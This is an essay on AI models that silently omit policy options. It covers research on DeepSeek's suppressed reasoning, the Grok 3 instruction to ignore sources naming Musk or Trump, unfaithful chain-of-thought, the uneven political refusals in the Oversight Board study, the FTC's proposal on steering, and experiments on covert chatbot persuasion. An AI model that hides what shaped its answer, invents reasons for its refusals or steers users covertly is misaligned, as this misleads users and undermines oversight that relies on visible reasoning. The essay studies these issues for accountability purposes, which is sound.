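When a model's written reasoning is visible, an analyst can count the options that appear in it but not in the answer. Suppose that, in 100 chats, enforcement appears in the reasoning in 80 and also in the answer in 60 of those. The model then drops enforcement 25 percent of the time. If heroin clinics appear in the reasoning in 40 chats and also in the answer in only two of those, the model drops them 95 percent of the time. Some loss is normal because an answer is nearly always shorter than the reasoning behind it, but the difference between the two rates needs explaining.

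*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara, 2025) compared the reasoning and answers that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced for 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was left out of the answer or reworded there. The losses were concentrated in references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation, a pattern that a need for brevity would not explain. Some answers also added language that resembled state propaganda.

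*R1dacted* (Ali Naseh and colleagues, 2025) collected prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model refused but other models answered. R1 also refused such prompts when run outside DeepSeek's service, which suggests that the refusals came at least partly from its training, not only from a filter on the company's website. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Can Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports that on some forbidden subjects, a version of R1 skipped its reasoning and went straight to an approved answer. An analyst who compared the reasoning with the answer in those cases would find nothing missing, because the reasoning was empty.

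The American chatbot Grok 3 provides a clearer case of an operator's instruction. In February 2025, users who asked it who spread the most misinformation could see in its reasoning an instruction to ignore sources naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump. An xAI executive confirmed the instruction, blamed an employee for adding it without approval, and said the company had removed it. Without the visible reasoning, users would have seen an ordinary answer that left out the two names.

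But written reasoning isn't a complete record of what influenced an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic added hints to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. So even if heroin clinics never appear in the reasoning, training may still steer the model away from them. Some companies also show users only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out more.

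### When models decline to criticise a government

The largest recent test of whether models reflect government limits on speech is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. Researchers asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them.

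The models refused 14 percent of the requests about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. The researchers sent every request in English from an Australian address, mostly to servers in the United States, so neither the language nor the user's location explains the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 percent and 59 percent respectively, and Llama 4 Maverick 0 and 30 percent, while Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. (The figures for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models are less certain, because a table about Taiwan contradicts the text, apparently through mixed-up labels.)

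The models' own explanations were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, and one refusal cited a rule covering "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five requested flyers each against Donald Trump and King Charles. An analyst who asks a model why it left out heroin clinics may also get a confident reason that has little to do with the cause.

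The Oversight Board could not determine why the refusal rates differed, and some of its results are hard to explain as models obeying foreign laws. Taiwan protects free speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent of requests about the other permissive places. Perhaps the model treats anything close to a dispute with China as sensitive. The models were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, so they did not favour authoritarian governments in general. When they advised against protesting in restrictive places, they often mentioned the danger to the protester.

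A refusal is also less harmful than a silent omission in one respect, because the user knows that something is missing and can try another model. The closest example of a silent omission in this study was a limerick that didn't criticize its target, and the researchers counted it as a refusal. To adapt the test to policy options, an analyst could ask a model how Thailand might protect free speech and check whether the answers include repealing its law against insulting the monarchy. The analyst could then ask the same question about a kingdom that has such a law but doesn't enforce it.

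### Who answers for an omission

Each party is responsible for a missing option roughly to the extent that it controls what the model says. The developer chooses the training text, the raters and the guidelines, while a company that builds a product on the model writes the model's standing instructions and may train it further. A government may have pressured either of them. A minister who consults the model remains responsible for the decision, and should not be able to blame a chatbot for omitting a policy that any competent official could have found.

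The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish government requests that affect their models' output and to tell users when a legal restriction or company policy has influenced an answer. Companies could do this for deliberate restrictions, because someone has to decide on them. They can't disclose accidental omissions they haven't discovered, so the comparable duty is to test for these and publish the results.

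In the United States, the main attempt to attach legal consequences to steering is a policy statement proposed on July 1, 2026 by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026), the FTC assumes that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, output that "faithfully and accurately achieves users' stated objectives". A company that secretly steers its system towards other objectives may therefore be deceiving its customers. Mistakes caused by technical limits aren't deceptive by themselves, but false claims about how often they happen may be.

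The FTC's proposed policy statement is aimed at ideology and state law. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reports that the statement's example of improper steering is a model secretly trained to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. The statement also covers changes that companies make under public pressure or to comply with a state law. The FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's AI law, accusing it of coercing companies into altering output to serve the state's ideological objectives. It argued that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict.

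### How the deception test would apply to a missing option

The FTC would use its usual test. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, set out the three things it must show:

- a company made a representation, left something out, or engaged in a practice
- this was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably under the circumstances
- it was material, meaning roughly that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did

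The FTC doesn't have to prove that any particular person was deceived.

In this legal test, an "omission" is something a company fails to tell customers about its product, whereas in an audit it is something the product leaves out of an answer. A list without consumption rooms therefore isn't a deceptive omission in itself. But suppose a company sells a policy assistant as objective and complete while secretly instructing it never to mention consumption rooms. Failing to disclose that instruction is an omission in the legal sense. It would probably mislead a reasonable buyer, and it is material if the buyer would otherwise have chosen a different assistant.

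If the same assistant leaves out consumption rooms only because training favoured more familiar measures, the FTC's theory hardly applies, since the company didn't steer the answer towards a hidden objective. The company could still be liable if it had advertised that the assistant lists every available option, because that claim would be false whatever the cause. The cause therefore matters legally as well as technically, and a published mention rate alone would not prove steering.

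A company can protect itself with a disclosure, but Arnold & Porter notes that the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, and that a line buried in the terms of service might not be enough. A firm that adapts another developer's model also faces some risk, even though it controls little of the underlying model.

### Objections to the proposal

In a joint filing, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. They argue that developers have no neutral version of a language model to return to, because a model is hardly usable until people have chosen which answers to prefer. They also compare the proposal to a rule for newspapers. Few people, they say, would call it consumer protection if an agency declared that readers expect the truth and required any paper with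 an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer.

Their free-speech argument applies directly to omission. They cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court described social media platforms as producing their own expression when they "include and exclude, organize and prioritize" what others have written. If that protection extends to AI models, a developer may have a constitutional right to leave heroin clinics out of its model's answers. The FTC would probably reply that it is targeting misleading claims about a product, not the choice of content. That reply is stronger where a company has made a specific claim than where the FTC has inferred a promise from the general marketing of chatbots.

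The inferred promise is the weakest part of the theory. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that the FTC offers no survey of what consumers expect. The FTC's footnotes quote xAI advertising Grok as truth-seeking and unfiltered and Anthropic advertising Claude as safe, accurate and secure, which are different promises. Sayyed (2026) adds that when the meaning of an implied claim isn't evident, the FTC's longstanding policy on deception requires outside evidence of how consumers understand it. The International Center for Law & Economics reviewed major providers' claims and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement.

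Jindia and colleagues, who work for the advocacy group Free Press, object that the policy would punish companies for correcting discrimination. They argue that a model trained on biased hiring records can produce inaccurate assessments, so reducing that bias doesn't make the model less accurate. They also consider the proposal a way for the administration to pressure companies over views it dislikes, because terms such as "ideological" have no clear definition.

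Another critic, the Washington think tank FDD (2026), asked the FTC to go further and treat undisclosed sources and foreign influence on a model's training as possible material omissions. Companies would struggle to comply if they don't know which of their training texts a foreign government influenced. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the FTC's premise speculative and contrasts it with the censorship the Oversight Board documented.

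The critics' most useful alternative is factual disclosure. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think a law requiring companies to publish their standing instructions might survive a free-speech challenge, because the text already exists and publishing it doesn't force a company to describe its own ideology. Such a law would have exposed the instruction to Grok, but it would not reveal which options training had made rare. Published mention rates would be more informative about those.

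As far as the public record shows, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is still a proposal. The comment period closed on July 31, 2026. At the end of August, the Federal Register entry still listed the statement as proposed, with no effective date, and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final statement would not have the force of law, so the FTC would have to bring a case against a company and persuade a court.

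### Rules for AI that the US government buys

The government has more freedom when it is the customer. Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

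The neutrality principle applies only to what developers intend, so it could cover training a model never to mention immigration enforcement, but not an accidental omission, however large. A vendor can also meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the model's standing instructions, which wouldn't reveal what its later training discouraged.

The order may also encourage omissions. It names ideas that the administration objects to, including unconscious bias and systemic racism. A vendor that wants federal contracts could find it safest to train a model to avoid remedies associated with those ideas, and other customers might receive the same model. An analyst could check for this by asking versions released before and after the order how a police force might reduce racial disparities, then comparing how often they mention a remedy such as bias training. A fall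 would be a reason to ask the vendor what had changed, though it wouldn't prove that the order was responsible.

### How control over the choices changes a result

Omitting options matters mainly if it changes what decision-makers choose. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal showed how much the outcome can depend on which options decision-makers see.

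Suppose a town spends 4 units of money on its schools, and its median voter wants it to spend 10. Half of the other voters want more than 10 and half want less. The school board wants to spend as much as possible, and it alone decides what goes on the ballot. Voters can accept the board's figure or reject it and stay at 4.

Suppose the median voter wants a budget of 10 and cares only about how far the actual budget is from that. Staying at 4 means a loss of 6, while a budget of 15 means a loss of 5, so the voter accepts 15. The board can win approval for any budget up to 16, where the losses are equal. In a vote between 10 and 16, 10 would win. By keeping 10 off the ballot, the board can get 6 more than the median voter wants without making any false claims.

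In general, for a fallback below the voter's preferred level, the highest budget the voter will accept is

highest acceptable budget = 2 × preferred level − fallback

| Fallback if voters reject the proposal | Highest budget the median voter accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 |

The board can extract more when the fallback is worse. This gives a way to test the theory, because the fallback would make no difference if voters got what the median voter wanted.

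Romer and Rosenthal used school budget votes in Oregon in the 1970s to test whether a school board can influence the result by choosing the proposal put to voters. State law let each district raise a certain amount without a vote, and a board that wanted more needed the voters' approval. In some districts the guaranteed amount was too small to keep the schools open. They found that those districts spent more than the median-voter theory predicted, which is consistent with boards using the threat of closure to win larger budgets. The districts may have differed in other ways, and a board that lost could return with a new proposal, so its control was incomplete. But the effect of the guaranteed amount is hard to explain if the board had no control over the result.

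Oregon's voters knew that a smaller budget was possible but couldn't vote for it. The minister, by contrast, can adopt any lawful policy, including one the chatbot left out, but she may not know it exists. The chatbot therefore has no power over a minister who already knows the options. It also lists several measures instead of one, and the minister loses little if one of them is nearly as good as the missing option.

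A rough formula shows when an omission would matter:

expected loss = (1 − k) × s × b

Here *k* is the chance that the minister hears of the option elsewhere, *s* is the chance that she adopts it once she knows about it, and *b* is the benefit if she does. Suppose heroin clinics would save 20 lives a year, there is a 10% chance that she would adopt them if she knew about them, and there is a 50% chance that her officials would mention them anyway. The expected loss from the omission is 0.5 × 0.1 × 20, or one life a year. If those officials all use the same model, *k* might fall to 0.1, and the expected loss would rise to 1.8 lives a year. The expected loss therefore grows as more of a minister's other advisers rely on the same source.

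### What selective answers do to readers

Readers are poor at noticing that a list is incomplete. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. Some saw a version with several major causes removed. They should have added the missing causes' share to the category for all other problems, but they added only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. An experienced minister may therefore also overestimate how complete a list of policy options is.

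Users don't seem to check much either. According to Steptoe, the FTC cites an AI developer's finding that more than 90 percent of the time, consumers accept output without further fact-checking. That figure covers all kinds of requests, many of them trivial, and a minister's office presumably checks more carefully. But fact-checkers look for false statements, so they could confirm every item on the minister's list without noticing the five missing options.

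Research on search engines offers a rough parallel. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015) gave undecided voters search results that ranked pages favourable to one candidate first. They reported that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20 percent or more, and that many people didn't notice the bias. Those voters could still find the less favourable pages further down the results, but someone reading a chatbot's answer can't see the options it leaves out.

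*Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, reports the closest experiment with chatbots and policy. About 300 Americans talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral model while they formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics and divided a city's budget among services such as education and public safety. People who used a biased model moved towards its position, even when it conflicted with their own party's. Those who knew more about AI seemed slightly less affected. But the biased models could make arguments as well as leave things out, so the experiment doesn't show how much the omissions contributed.

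Chatbots may also affect what people look for. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Nikhil Sharma, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao found that people who used a chatbot to research a controversial topic asked more one-sided questions than people who used ordinary web search. A chatbot that shared the user's opinion made this worse. People who ask more one-sided questions are less likely to come across a missing option by accident, which reduces *k* in the formula above.

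### Why covert argument is a different test

The strongest evidence that chatbots have little hidden influence comes from *Eight Weeks of Stealth AI Persuasion Has Little Effect on Political Views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Its 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

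This should reassure anyone who fears that a chatbot can gradually change a population's politics unnoticed, but it is weaker evidence about omission. The participants already had a view on the policy, so the chatbot had to change their minds, and they could answer its arguments with their own reasons and loyalties. If a chatbot leaves out heroin-assisted treatment, a minister who has never heard of it has no view to defend and no argument to answer, so the omission could affect her decision without persuading her of anything.

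Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla also measured a different outcome, which was how far people supported a policy they knew about. An omission might prevent a decision without changing any existing opinion, because nobody proposed the option. Support shifted in their open conversation, when the chatbot discussed the policy with people directly, which suggests that mentioning an option could matter a great deal. But arguing for a policy is more than listing it, so the 21-point figure can't be used to estimate the effect of adding an option to a list.

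Researchers could measure that effect by giving some policy officials the minister's five-item answer and others the same answer plus heroin-assisted treatment. All the officials could consult other sources before recommending three measures each. If 20 percent of those who saw the treatment listed recommended it and only 2 percent of the others did, about 50 officials in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. If both groups recommended it equally often, the omission would have made no difference to their advice, even if the model left the treatment out of every answer.
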